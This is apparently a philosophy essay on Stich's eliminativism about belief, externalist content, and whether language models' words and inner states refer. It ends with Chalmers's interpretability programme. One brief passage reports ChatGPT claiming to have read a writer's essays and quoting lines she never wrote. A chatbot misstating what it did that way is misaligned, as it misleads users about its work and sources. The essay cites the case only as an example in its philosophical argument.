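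Horgan and Woodward (1985), in *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay*, add that folk psychology consists of principles about what people with certain beliefs and desires will do, and the claim that people generally have the beliefs and desires we attribute to them. The principles could be true even if nobody had any beliefs, just as logicians count "all unicorns have horns" as true if there are no unicorns. Horgan and Woodward take Stich's 1983 book to be attacking mainly the claim that people have beliefs. To support that attack, the argument from duplicates needs the further premise that if science leaves out beliefs, they do not exist.

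### Fodor's three conditions

Fodor thought that the collapse of folk psychology would be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species". Stich wondered what would count as a collapse, since Fodor already granted that much of what people think about beliefs must be false, and that science could not classify beliefs as common sense does. Fodor answered with a stipulation. A psychological theory endorses beliefs and desires if it posits states that meet three conditions:

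1. They are semantically evaluable, which for a belief means that it can be true or false.
2. They have causal powers.
3. The generalisations implicit in everyday belief-desire psychology are largely true of them.

Stich was not sure that he had any intuitions about what is essential to belief, but he agreed to play by Fodor's rules.

Stich thought Fodor was clearly right about causal powers, because the states that a correct computational theory posits are bound to have them. He thought Fodor was wrong about the generalisations. Fodor had hoped to restate them in terms of narrow content, which Stich had already argued was too coarse for a computational psychology. Stich thought Fodor was probably wrong about semantic evaluability too, because it is hard to see how a state could be true or false if its content varies with the conversation.

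Stich seems to judge folk psychology's generalisations too harshly, because they can be true even if they leave out much of how the mind works. A map that leaves out half the streets of London may still show the rest accurately. People who reason badly are exceptions to some of the generalisations, but Stich would need a great many exceptions to show that folk psychology is mostly wrong.

Stich's conclusion about semantic evaluability is also open to doubt. Whether a man counts as tall depends on whether the conversation is about jockeys or basketball players, but once that is clear, calling him tall can be true.

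Even if Stich's score is right, it doesn't show that there are no beliefs. Fodor's conditions test whether a theory endorses beliefs, and a theory can fail to endorse something without implying that it doesn't exist. Still, folk psychology treats beliefs as causes of behaviour. If a complete science of those causes had no category corresponding to belief, a defender of beliefs would have to explain how beliefs relate to the causes it does include.

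### Causes without matching categories

Horgan and Woodward argue that this is easier than Stich and Paul Churchland suppose. In 1981, Churchland objected that folk psychology explains almost nothing about sleep, learning or mental illness, that it has hardly changed in 2,500 years, and that neuroscientists have little prospect of reducing it to their own theory.

Horgan and Woodward see no reason why a theory of human action should also explain sleep. People once demanded that theories of optics also explain the physiology and psychology of vision, which held optics back. They also doubt that folk psychology has stagnated, since people today appeal more readily to unconscious motives and situational pressures. And an old way of explaining things may be right. People have long judged, for example, that a rock broke a pot or that a camel died for lack of water.

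In their answer about reduction, which matters most here, Horgan and Woodward appeal to Davidson's view that every particular mental event is a particular brain event, although no strict laws connect *kinds* of mental event with *kinds* of brain event. If Davidson is right, Jones's belief can exist and cause his dash even if neuroscientists never find a type of brain state that corresponds to believing one has won a lottery. Horgan and Woodward add that mental properties supervene on physical ones. Duplicates can still differ in belief, so long as the physical properties include those of the believer's surroundings.

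This is a good reply to those who infer from Stich's conclusion about science that there are no beliefs. But it does not answer the 1978 argument itself, because anyone who gives this reply abandons the laws about beliefs that Stich was attacking.

When people say that Jones ran because he believed he had won the lottery, they usually mean that he would have stayed in his chair if he had believed he had lost. That is true, because his brain would then have been in a different state. Everyday explanations rely on the fact that differences in belief normally go with differences in the brain. Jones's duplicate is an exception. His brain is the same but his surroundings differ, so his state has a different content and still produces the same dash. One might object that it therefore makes no difference that Jones's belief is about this particular lottery, but people hardly ever have to explain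 cases like this.

### Inspector Clouseau and the butler

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), Ramsey, Stich and Garon gave an argument for eliminativism that concerns how the brain stores beliefs and does not involve duplicates. Stich retells their main example in *Do True Believers Exist?* A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, so he concludes that the butler is lying. According to common sense, he may have drawn this conclusion because of his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both, and there is generally a fact about which it was.

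Ramsey, Stich and Garon said that folk psychology is therefore committed to *propositional modularity*, the view that beliefs have content, cause behaviour and other mental states, and are functionally discrete, which means roughly that a person can gain or lose them one at a time. Some connectionist networks seem to lack discrete beliefs. They store everything they have learned across the same units and connections, so no part of the network represents only that the hotel is closed. The three argued that in such a network one cannot say which belief led to which conclusion. They concluded that if human memory works like this, beliefs do not exist, just as there is no phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released.

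The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a test that would work even for these networks. On this test, a belief causes an action if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without believing that there had been a crash, but would have dialled without believing that cats have fur. Stich answered that the test fails in Clouseau's case. Suppose the belief about the train led Clouseau to his conclusion. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion anyway.

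This argument counts against beliefs about prime numbers as much as beliefs about water, and it would apply even if all content were narrow. It also depends on which model of memory is correct, so a discovery about the brain could refute it.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, replied that a representation can have effects even if it has no place of its own in the network. She compared such a representation to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. Geneticists say the gene causes the disease, although its complicated chemical structure probably has no special significance in biochemistry. In the same way, a belief could be a cause in psychology even if the pattern of activity behind it looks arbitrary to someone studying the network.

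Her analogy shows how beliefs could be causes in such a network, but not which belief made Clouseau suspicious. Egan suggests that the network's current pattern of activity may explain which beliefs have an effect on a given occasion, but somebody would have to show how to identify those beliefs from the pattern.

### How little folk psychology claims

Egan also argues that folk psychology makes very few claims about the mind's inner workings. On her "minimalist" view, it holds that beliefs are internal states that can be true or false, and that they cause actions and other mental states in the ways the familiar generalisations describe. It leaves science to explain how a brain or a computer produces such states.

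Her evidence comes partly from children, who have the concepts of belief, desire and intention by the age of six or seven. Psychologists have found no sign that these children have any view about whether the brain stores each belief separately. Adults also largely agree about what other people believe, although they disagree about what beliefs are or have no idea.

Egan describes a way that even a view that claims so little could be false. If Martian scientists were moving most human bodies by remote control, we might still predict what those bodies did by attributing beliefs to them, but the beliefs would not be causing the behaviour. Horgan and Woodward mention a less exotic possibility, that some version of radical behaviourism turns out to be the correct psychology.

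The argument from duplicates is compatible with everything on Egan's short list, because Oscar and his duplicate both have internal states that can be true or false and that make them turn on taps. Egan accepts Stich's later claim that belief attributions vary with the speaker's purposes, and her defence is less effective against it. If speakers with different purposes can differ over what Mrs T. believes, they may also differ over which generalisations apply to her. Folk psychology could still be true each time someone uses it, but its claims would not be quite the same each time.

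Daniel Dennett's defence depends even less on how the brain works. In passages that Horgan and Woodward quote, he describes beliefs and desires as "idealized fictions in an action-predicting, action-explaining calculus" and compares them to the components into which a physicist divides a force. If he is right, nothing scientists discover inside people's heads could show that people lack beliefs, as long as they behave as their beliefs would lead us to expect. Stich's claims about context would not threaten folk psychology either, because a useful fiction can vary with its use. But Horgan and Woodward object that a fiction cannot cause anybody to run to a telephone. Dennett protects beliefs from science by giving up the claim that they are causes, and most people who say that Jones ran because he believed he had won would want to keep that claim.

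Lynne Rudder Baker tries to preserve the claim that people act because of what they believe, without looking for beliefs in the brain. In *Explaining Attitudes* (1995), she argues for what she calls practical realism. On this view, whether Jones believes that he has won depends on what he would do, say and think in various circumstances, not on his having a particular brain state. Explanations that mention his belief are good if they work in ordinary life, whether or not brain science supports them.

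An eliminativist will answer that explanations in terms of witchcraft also had a place in ordinary life, and even in courts of law. But folk psychology works better. If someone tells Jones that he has misread a digit, he will stop running, and anyone who knows what he believes can predict this. People who tried to end a famine by burning witches had no comparable success. Folk psychology's success is good evidence that it gets something right, though it does not settle whether that something is a state of the brain, as Horgan and Woodward think, or a fact about the whole person, as Baker does.

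### What "folk psychology" is a name for

So far the question has been whether folk psychology is true. Stich and Ravenscroft point out that, in some senses of the term, folk psychology can be neither true nor false.

Some philosophers use "folk psychology" to mean the commonplaces about the mind that nearly everybody accepts, or a theory that organises them. One commonplace is that a normal person who watches a traffic light change from red to green usually comes to believe that it has changed. Another is that someone at a bar who wants to order a beer, and has no stronger conflicting desire, will typically order one. Stich and Ravenscroft call this reading *external* because nobody needs to have the theory in their head.

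On an *internal* reading, folk psychology is whatever people have in their heads that enables them to predict and explain what others do. Stich and Ravenscroft illustrate this with Fodor's story of a little man in the head who looks up how to tie shoelaces in a book. The book might contain only instructions, such as "take the left free end of the shoelace in the left hand". Instructions can be useful or useless, but not true or false, so if people predict each other's behaviour by following them, folk psychology in the internal sense cannot be false. The same would be true if the knowledge were stored in a connectionist network that nobody could translate into statements in a principled way.

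A third possibility is that people predict what others will do by imagining themselves in the same situation and seeing what they would decide. According to this *simulation theory*, people do not need an inner theory of the mind. Stich and Shaun Nichols once argued that eliminativism would collapse if the simulation theory were true, since there would be no folk theory to be false. Ravenscroft helped persuade Stich that this conclusion was too hasty, because people would still accept the commonplaces, and those could be mistaken.

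Eliminativism is therefore easier to defend if eliminativists use "folk psychology" in the external sense. But there may be several equally good ways to organise the commonplaces into a theory, so it may not be clear which theory they have to refute. The commonplaces are also hard to doubt. Oscar and his duplicate conform to them equally well, so the argument from duplicates gives no reason to reject them.

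### From a false theory to no beliefs

Stich used to think that if scientists showed folk psychology to be badly wrong, it would more or less follow that there were no beliefs. By 1991 he had noticed a gap in this argument, and he wrote that the gap got bigger the more he tried to repair it.

The gap concerns what the word "belief" refers to. Eliminativists tended to assume descriptivism about theoretical terms, usually without saying so. On that view, if nothing fits most of folk psychology's claims about beliefs, then "belief" refers to nothing. But if a few mistakes in a theory could stop its terms from referring, almost nothing that people now believe in would exist, since nearly every theory contains some mistakes.

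William Lycan preferred a causal-historical theory, on which "belief" could refer to some inner state that people have always talked about but poorly understood. Scientists might then discover that people had been wrong about most of its properties. Ramsey, Stich and Garon objected that by this reasoning phlogiston also exists, since one could say that it is oxygen and that the early chemists were wrong about a lot of things. They suggested that the right theory of reference must lie between these extremes.

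In 1991, Stich gave up looking for a theory of reference that would settle whether "belief" refers to anything. Philosophers test theories of reference against people's intuitions, so he took philosophers to be describing a theory that people already hold without being aware of it. He saw no reason why that theory should have an answer for every case. He invited readers to choose a scientific theory they accept, imagine its claims turning out false one at a time, and ask at each stage whether its central term still refers to anything. In his experience, people soon stop having clear intuitions, though he admitted that he did not have the data to establish this. If he was right, then as more of folk psychology turned out to be false, there would gradually cease to be a fact about whether "belief" refers, and eliminativism would be neither true nor false.

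He also doubted the answer would matter. The causal chain that connects the name "Rebecca" with his daughter is quite unlike the one that connects "quark" with quarks, and he thought only common sense groups such chains together as reference. Grouping them differently would define another relation, which he called REFERENCE*. Even if "belief" referred to nothing, it might REFER* to many things.

Stich developed these doubts in *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996). In his replies to critics, Stich says that its argument was long and that many readers found it obscure, and he gives a shorter one that he worked out with Michael Bishop in 1998. Let R be whatever relation between words and things a theory of reference describes. To draw a conclusion about beliefs from such a theory, one needs this premise:

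If the word "belief" does not stand in R to anything, then there are no beliefs.

Not every relation makes such a premise true. We could define a relation that connects the word "cat" only with three-headed dogs. Nothing stands in that relation to the word, but cats exist. Someone who wants to use a theory of reference to settle what exists must therefore show that the relation it describes makes the premise true. Stich did not know how to show this, and he thought nobody else did either.

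Frank Jackson replied that philosophers should choose the reference relation that matters when they ask what exists. He thinks words refer as they do because people use them to make the contents of their thoughts public. Stich answered that he could go through the whole argument for eliminativism silently and would still have to decide whether beliefs don't exist, or exist but are not as folk psychology describes them. A theory that explains what words refer to by the content of thoughts does not settle what his thoughts about beliefs refer to.

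Stich's retreat seems right. Jackson had persuaded him that if the existence of beliefs depended on a theory of reference, so would the existence of Venus, and astronomers don't need such a theory to know that Venus exists. But Stich gave up only a way of arguing that there are no beliefs, and did not conclude that there are. The question remains how wrong people can be about something before it is better to say that it doesn't exist. Chemists dropped phlogiston, but astronomers who learned that the stars are not fixed to a sphere still believed in stars. If people's only mistake about beliefs were to expect scientific laws about them, beliefs would be much more like stars than like phlogiston.

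### Whether science does use belief

The last step of the autonomy argument also assumes that science will do without belief. Stich came to doubt that too. Egan had argued that other branches of psychology appeal to beliefs and desires, whatever is true of computational psychology. One of her examples is attribution theory, which studies how people explain successes and failures, and how those explanations affect their self-esteem. Stich thought attribution theory was no longer flourishing, but that other research, such as the work on biases, better supported her claim.

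Peter Godfrey-Smith's work suggested to Stich why psychological research that appeals to beliefs might succeed even if everyday attributions of belief are vague and variable. Scientists often study a simple, imaginary system that resembles the real one, without saying exactly how closely or in what respects. Biologists and physicists do well with such models. If psychologists use everyday talk of belief in the same way, its looseness may even help them.

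In *The Science of Belief: A Progress Report* (2021), Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum argue that a science of belief is already producing general findings. They argue that people automatically accept a claim when they take it in and can reject it only afterwards, that people store beliefs in many separate groups, and that they protect their most central beliefs from conflicting evidence. Such generalisations may fit Stich's cases well. If people protect their most central beliefs, Oscar and his duplicate will both do so, whichever liquid the beliefs are about. A psychologist can also study this behaviour without an exact standard for when two people believe the same thing.

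In *The Belief Illusion* (2016), Joseph Jenson uses other experiments to argue for the opposite conclusion. He argues that independent ways of detecting something real should agree. But what people say they believe often differs sharply from what their other behaviour suggests, so he thinks scientists should stop positing beliefs. This mismatch makes belief hard to measure, but it may not be a reason to abandon the concept, since people can be insincere or mistaken about themselves, and someone who stores beliefs in separate groups might speak from one and act from another. Jenson's argument also does not depend on duplicates, and it would be just as strong if belief depended only on what is inside the head.

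Even when scientists appeal to content, it may not be the content of beliefs. Caitlin Mace and Adina Roskies argue that neuroscientists cannot identify the brain signals that carry information without first deciding what those signals represent. They conclude that content is part of neuroscientific theory and not just a commentary on it. *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies* agrees that researchers have to look for signals that correlate with something they can vary or measure, such as a feature of a stimulus or an aspect of behaviour. But Stich, in his reply to Egan, had already distinguished this kind of content, which depends on what a signal tracks, from the content of everyday belief.

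## Whether a language model's states can be about the world

Externalists hold that what a person's belief is about depends partly on the person's surroundings. They also hold that people can talk about things they have never encountered, because of their relations to other speakers. If this extends to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, then a model trained only on text could have states about lakes and apples, not just strings of letters, even though it has never been near a lake or an apple. Anyone who makes this extension has to decide which relations matter, such as the model's relations to the people who wrote its training text, to its designers or to its users.

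*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye 2025) describes how a language model works. A program splits text into "tokens" (not in the philosophers' sense), which are often parts of words, and gives each one a number. The model converts each number into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and calculates how likely each token is to come next. During training, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's *weights*, the numerical settings that determine what it computes. Developers then train the model further on more specialised material, often using people's ratings of its answers. Many current systems also take images as input and use tools such as web search, so text is no longer their only link with the world.

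Most of the debate has been about a model's words rather than its inner states, and an answer about one need not apply to the other. For example, a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is about pesticides even though nothing inside the photocopier is.

### Peano and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine ants at a picnic whose trail happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Meanwhile, Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence in a text message. Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved this, but the ants have not said anything. The question is whether a model's sentences are more like Luke's message or the ants' trail.

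The case works like Kripke's story about Gödel and Schmidt. Luke had never heard of Peano until he read an article consisting of that one sentence, so his only substantial belief about Peano is false, though it is true of Gödel. He still refers to Peano, because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.

Mandelkern and Linzen use this case to answer the common objection that models receive only strings of symbols, whose form cannot determine what they refer to. They reply that the strings in the training text have histories that connect them to things in the world. Luke can use the name "Peano" without knowing its history, so a model may be able to do the same.

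They also describe Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. If Izzy learned to write "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", most people would presumably accept that he was referring to Peano. This is good evidence that isolation does not prevent reference. But Izzy is human, and readers will assume that he wants to get out, so the case does not show that a system without wants or intentions could refer.

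Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers whose use of, for example, "Peano" goes back to Peano. They do not claim to have proved that models' words refer. Models converse in fairly ordinary ways, which counts in favour of including them in the community. Membership may also require some implicit intention to use words as the community does. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models can have this intention, but warn against demanding more of a model than of a child, who can refer to things without any clear idea of a speech community. They mention that Patrick Butlin reached a different conclusion, arguing that externalism supports reference for chatbots but not for language models.

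Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, had already defended an externalist view of AI. They thought philosophers had designed externalist theories with only humans in mind, and that one should remove the specifically human details before applying the theories to machines. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, they proposed that a system can refer to an object if that object is the dominant causal source of a body of information the system received in training. For example, texts containing the name "Peano" exist largely because of Peano, even if many of them are wrong about him. On this view, finding out what a model's output is about requires looking at where its training data came from, and not only at its calculations.

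### Whether borrowing a word takes an intention

Saul Kripke, whose account of names inspired this argument, thought that a name's history was not enough, and wrote that people who pick up a name must also intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, therefore denies that Kripke's account makes it easy for a model's words to refer. He calls the view that a word's history alone determines its reference "naïve externalism", and argues that it cannot even explain what "water" refers to.

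History explains why "water" on Earth refers to H2O and not to XYZ, the liquid on Twin Earth, because there was no XYZ on Earth when people developed the word, but it does not explain why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen, since oxygen was present whenever water was. Ostertag considers whether ordinary speakers might defer to chemists, who would use the word only for pure samples of H2O. But chemists ask for glasses of water like anyone else, and even in the laboratory what they count as water varies with the experiment. Speakers would have to defer to the right uses, and it is hard to see how they could without the beliefs and abilities that naïve externalists wanted to leave out.

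This is a serious problem for a theory of how "water" first came to refer to H2O, but less clearly one for people who learn the word later. By the time Luke uses "water", other people have somehow settled that it does not refer to oxygen, so he does not have to. If a model can inherit a word's reference, it might inherit the one that people have already settled. It is harder to say whether inheriting a reference requires the intention that Kripke described. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could refer if the model had such intentions, or if Kripke was wrong to require deference, but he has doubts about both.

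Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that intentions are necessary and that models lack them. In one of their examples, Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she thinks she has seen the animal. It is actually a piece of sports equipment, and everyone else takes her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still say her statement is false, because she meant the animal. More generally, any set of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something about the speaker has to determine which language she is using.

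They do not require a speaker to think about her intentions. It is enough that Sita has a concept of the animal, that the concept corresponds to one meaning of "bat", and that it leads her to say the word. They argue that models have nothing comparable:

- Training a model consists of getting it to predict tokens, so if it has any intentions, they are to predict tokens.
- The token sequence "bat" has the same vector whether the text is about animals or cricket.
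- The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its vectors indicates that they stand for words.

They raise a similar difficulty for Cappelen and Dever's principle. Millions of people are called Muhammad, but a model has just one vector for the name. If the boxer Muhammad Ali is the dominant source of that vector, then the model would refer to him even when telling another Muhammad his credit score. They also point out that an effect does not always represent its cause, since rain may be the dominant source of a puddle, but the puddle is not about the rain.

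The claim about "bat" is true of the vector a model starts with, but the model then changes that vector according to the surrounding text. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) describe how training pushes the vectors for "racket" in one direction near words like "tennis" and "serve", and in another near "din" and "banging". They cite strong evidence that models distinguish word senses in this way. The same process could separate many of the Muhammads. This weakens the objection from ambiguity, but being caused by something is still not sufficient for representing it.

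A model's words might instead get their reference from its designers. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects Steffen Koch's argument that chains like Kripke's connect a model's names to people. It holds that the model's outputs can still be true or false, and its subtitle points to "design intention" as the source. Stone and Stojnić think designers have too little control for this to work. The people who design a bank's form letters decide what the letters will convey, but no designer decided what ChatGPT's "that" should refer to in the middle of a particular conversation.

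### Words that nobody intended

Stone and Stojnić argue that a model's sentences have their ordinary meanings whether or not the model has intentions, because the same is true of human sentences. Suppose someone intends to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae" by mistake. The sentence is still about rats, and it would lose the speaker a point in a trivia contest.

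On their account, the word a person has used depends on which item the brain's language system selected from its store of words, and on whether that item traces back through other speakers to the word's first use. This selection is automatic and sometimes goes wrong. A model selects words by a different process, but its words also trace back to their first uses, through the text it learned them from. Linguistic conventions then give the words their meaning. The model need not intend to follow these conventions, just as a chess program can make a legal move without intending to obey the rules.

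Stone and Stojnić say much the same about pronouns. They think a convention fixes what a pronoun refers to, whatever the speaker meant, though many philosophers think the speaker's intention determines it. One of the examples Stone and Stojnić give as evidence is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her". People tend to hear this as a mistake, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her", even though it would make sense for "her" to refer to Thatcher.

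Slips of the tongue are convincing evidence that speakers need not intend each word they use. But a person who says "rats" instead of "cats" is still trying to speak English and to tell somebody something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could therefore accept the example and still maintain that a system with no intentions of any kind would not be speaking English.

Stone and Stojnić also argue that critics of chatbots need the outputs to have meaning. In 2025 ChatGPT told the writer Amanda Guinzburg that it had read her essays, and quoted lines from them that she had never written. To call these claims false, one has to take the words in their ordinary sense. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think instead that readers interpret a chatbot's output by pretending that a competent speaker produced it, which gives it what they call "ersatz" meaning. A critic could also call the output false on this reading,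 so the need for criticism does not decide between the two views.

Names that a model invents are a harder case because they have no history in the training text. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald asked GPT-4 to rename a historical figure and describe the person's life. It produced "Marion Starlight", a critic of the French monarchy who became increasingly paranoid and died during the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald thought the name referred to Robespierre, and that this was possible only if GPT-4 intended it to. Stone and Stojnić reply that if a confused friend wrote a similar description while trying to describe Paul Barras, another politician of the period, the text would still be about Robespierre. But one could equally say that the friend was writing about Barras and got the facts wrong, as Luke did about Peano.

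Even if Stone and Stojnić are right, they have shown only that a model's *sentences* can be about the world. They say the chatbot need not mean anything by them. Stich asked about the content of beliefs, so their view leaves open whether a model's inner states can be about the world.

### Meaning as a role in reasoning

An individualist can look for the meaning of inner states in how they relate to one another. According to *conceptual role semantics*, what a word means for someone depends on how that person uses the associated concept in reasoning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill have used this idea to argue that models' outputs can be meaningful. It suits models well because they learn a great deal about how words are connected.

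The word "and" is the easiest case. Someone who accepts A and accepts B can infer "A and B", and someone who accepts "A and B" can infer either part. On this theory, any person or model that follows this pattern of inference means *and* by "and".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electronic component called an AND-gate has the same pattern. It gives a high voltage if both its inputs are high, but nobody thinks it has the concept of conjunction. They conclude that the pattern amounts to conjunction only if A and B already stand for things that can be true or false.

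An individualist could reply that a language model's states have far more connections than an AND-gate. The state for "water" is linked to those for rain, thirst, rivers, ice and thousands of other things, and few interpretations would make sense of all these links. This makes the theory more plausible, but it still leaves out any connection between these states and an actual liquid. The theory also has difficulty explaining Luke's case, since his inferences about Peano would fit Gödel better. Hattiangadi and Schoubye mention a stronger proposal by Søgaard, who argues that the arrangement of a model's vectors closely resembles the structure of the physical world. But the vectors would match the structure of Twin Earth equally well, since XYZ also falls as rain and fills the rivers.

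### Two models from two planets

Suppose that Earth and Twin Earth each have an archive of everything people wrote before 1750, when nobody could tell H2O from XYZ, and that the two archives match letter for letter. (Later writing would differ, because chemists on Earth would mention H2O and those on Twin Earth would mention XYZ.) A company on each planet trains a model on its own archive, using the same program, starting values and order of texts, so the two models end up with identical weights. Both models produce the sentence "Water quenches thirst".

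Unlike Oscar and his duplicate, the models contain no water, so they can be exactly alike. Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a similar example, in which people write the same texts but mean very different things by them, and a model trained on those texts would plausibly learn the same weights. It is hard to imagine people who mean such different things writing exactly the same texts. The Twin Earth version avoids this difficulty, because before 1750 the difference between the liquids would not have affected what anyone wrote.

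Here is what each theory seems to imply about the word "water":

| Theory | The model trained on Earth | The model trained on Twin Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Refers to H2O, if the model belongs to the speech community | Refers to XYZ, on the same condition |
| The "dominant source" principle in *Making AI Intelligible* | Refers to H2O | Refers to XYZ |
| Ostertag | Refers to H2O only if the model can intend to refer, or if reference does not require deference | Refers to XYZ only on the same conditions |
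| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Has no meaning | Has no meaning |
| Stone and Stojnić | Refers to H2O | Refers to XYZ |
| Conceptual role semantics | Has a meaning that does not single out either liquid | Has the same meaning |

If "water" refers to different liquids in the two models, nobody could discover this by comparing their weights. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to find out what a model believes by looking only inside it. Suppose the company on Twin Earth sent a copy of its model to Earth. Engineers would have two identical files, and if they lost the labels, they could not tell which model's "water" referred to XYZ.

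The theories might also disagree about when the reference of the model's "water" would change. Suppose people on Earth use the imported model for years and connect it to cameras pointed at lakes. The principle from *Making AI Intelligible* mentions only information from training, so "water" would refer to XYZ until somebody retrained the model. A theory based on membership in a speech community could allow the reference to change sooner, as it might for Oscar if he moved to Twin Earth and stayed there.

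Tools also make it harder to say what is inside a model. In a later paper, *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) ask whether a database that a system regularly consults counts as internal or external, and whether two copies of one network are internal duplicates if they run on computers of different power. The two models here are duplicates if we count only the weights, but perhaps not if we also count the databases they search.

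Suppose a third company fills a file with random numbers and by coincidence gets exactly the same weights. This model would answer questions as well as the other two, but nobody trained it, so no causal history connects its word "water" to any liquid or speaker. If reference depends on history, then like the ants' trail, its sentences are not about anything, at least until people start to use the model. Conceptual role semantics, by contrast, treats all three models alike.

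Externalism can therefore support or undermine the claim that a model's states are about the world. If content depends partly on things outside the model, a word it uses can refer to Peano even though everything the model associates with that word fits Gödel. But a model that works perfectly well can also lack content because it has the wrong history. Someone who thinks the third model's answers mean just as much as the others' has a reason to doubt that history determines meaning.

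### Rules unlike ours

All of these theories were first developed for people. Cappelen and Dever suggest that the content of an AI system might depend on quite different facts. They call the study of what makes words mean what they do *metasemantics*, and they argue that even human words could have got their meanings in a different way. Names refer to whoever is at the start of the causal chain partly because speakers treat that person as the one who matters. If speakers had ignored the history of names and cared only about descriptions, an individualist theory might have been true of their language.

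Cappelen and Dever's example of an unfamiliar rule concerns GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model trained on web pages collected by an archiving service called Common Crawl. They suggest that what GPT-3 means by "snow is white" may depend on how Common Crawl extracts and stores text. If so, the models from Earth and Twin Earth might mean the same thing by "water" after all, provided both archives stored their texts in the same way.

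The content might also be unfamiliar. Suppose a system searches medical records, weather reports and traffic data to find out why people in some community are dying younger. It might identify a cause that does not fit any human category, such as disease or violence. People could try to learn the new category from examples, or look for the closest one they already have. Cappelen and Dever also warn that a system that produces grammatical English may not mean what an English speaker would mean by it.

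They recognise that suggestions of this kind can be too easy to make. In their example, Alex claims that a pet rock is saying that it is snowing, on the grounds that rocks get their content from the position of their quartz crystals. To rule out such claims, anyone who proposes a new rule must explain why it is a rule about *content*. They compare this with identifying a recession among creatures who have no money. A slump in barter might count as one, because a recession is a slowdown in economic activity, but a widespread need for haircuts would not.

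By this standard, the suggestion about Common Crawl is not yet convincing, since it includes no explanation of why the way a service stores web pages should affect whether a sentence is true. Cappelen and Dever's example of a system that helps guide the economy is more promising. The system's outputs might represent probabilities over sets of strategies for certain games, and this might be the best explanation of how well the system does its job. An unfamiliar rule seems less likely for a chatbot, because its developers train it to give answers that people find useful when read as ordinary English.

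## Whether beliefs can be attributed to AI systems when content depends on surroundings

In a fictional but plausible example, a company runs two copies of an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The copies have the same weights and instructions, but one works on Ann's computer and the other on Ben's. Each copy searches for a spreadsheet called "budget", receives the same error message, and writes in its notes "the file is missing". Ann deleted her spreadsheet last week, so her copy's note is true. Ben's spreadsheet is still in its folder, but a faulty index hides it from the search, so his copy's note is false. Both copies then restore last month's version from a backup, which recovers Ann's budget but overwrites a month of Ben's work.

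If the copies have beliefs at all, Stich's test implies that they have different ones, since one copy's belief is true and the other's is false. But the same calculations led both copies to send the same command. Under the autonomy principle, a science of these agents could not use the belief that the file is missing to explain the command.

### Duplicates made of software

Human duplicates are hypothetical, but engineers routinely copy programs. These copies are duplicates in a weaker sense than Stich's, because they share a computation but not an arrangement of atoms. Most language models also choose each token partly at random, so two copies soon produce different outputs unless engineers fix the random choices. The weaker sense is enough here, because anyone who explains the agents' behavior by their computations will treat the two copies alike.

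Ordinary copies reproduce only some of Stich's cases. Ann's and Ben's copies have the same training history, so there is no reason to think they mean different things by "spreadsheet". They differ because each copy uses "the file" to refer to something on the computer it is using. They are like the two rivals for the presidency who each believe "I will win", and Lewis's account of such beliefs works well here. Each copy ascribes to itself the property of working on a computer from which the file is missing, and only Ann's copy has that property.

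The man in the freezer also has a counterpart in AI, because a model's weights usually stay the same after training while the world changes. A model whose training text ended before an election may still name the old president afterwards, so its answer has gone from true to false without any change in the weights. Twin Earth is harder to reproduce because it requires two models with identical weights and different training histories.

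### Reading a system's beliefs from its mechanisms

Many researchers want to find out what an AI system believes by examining its workings. Interpretability research tries to explain what AI systems do in terms people can understand. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sets out a programme for using it to identify *propositional attitudes*, states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case.

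He argues that finding out which concepts are active in a system isn't enough. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active, the system might be representing that it should kill humans or that it shouldn't. Finding the proposition isn't enough either, because a system that represents a certain group as often being refused loans might believe that this happens or have it as a goal.

The long-term aim is a *thought log*, a running list of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement that a certain queen move will win (with a probability of 0.8), the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. A complete log is probably impossible, because a system that believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it. Chalmers suggests logging only the judgements that are active at the time.

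The programme comes from a thought experiment by Lewis, in which we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl and have to work out what he believes, wants and means. Chalmers replaces the physical facts about Karl with the computational facts about an AI system. Engineers can know nearly all of these, whereas nobody has ever known the complete state of a human brain.

Getting from computation to content requires a theory of what makes a state represent one thing and not another. According to Chalmers, most such theories appeal to information, use or both. If information determines content, a state represents whatever it reliably occurs with, perhaps in the conditions under which the system learned. If use determines content, what a state represents depends on what it leads the system to do. Both ideas give a sensible result for Ben's copy. Its state normally occurs when a file is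 missing and normally leads the copy to restore it, so the state represents a missing file even on the occasion when the file is there.

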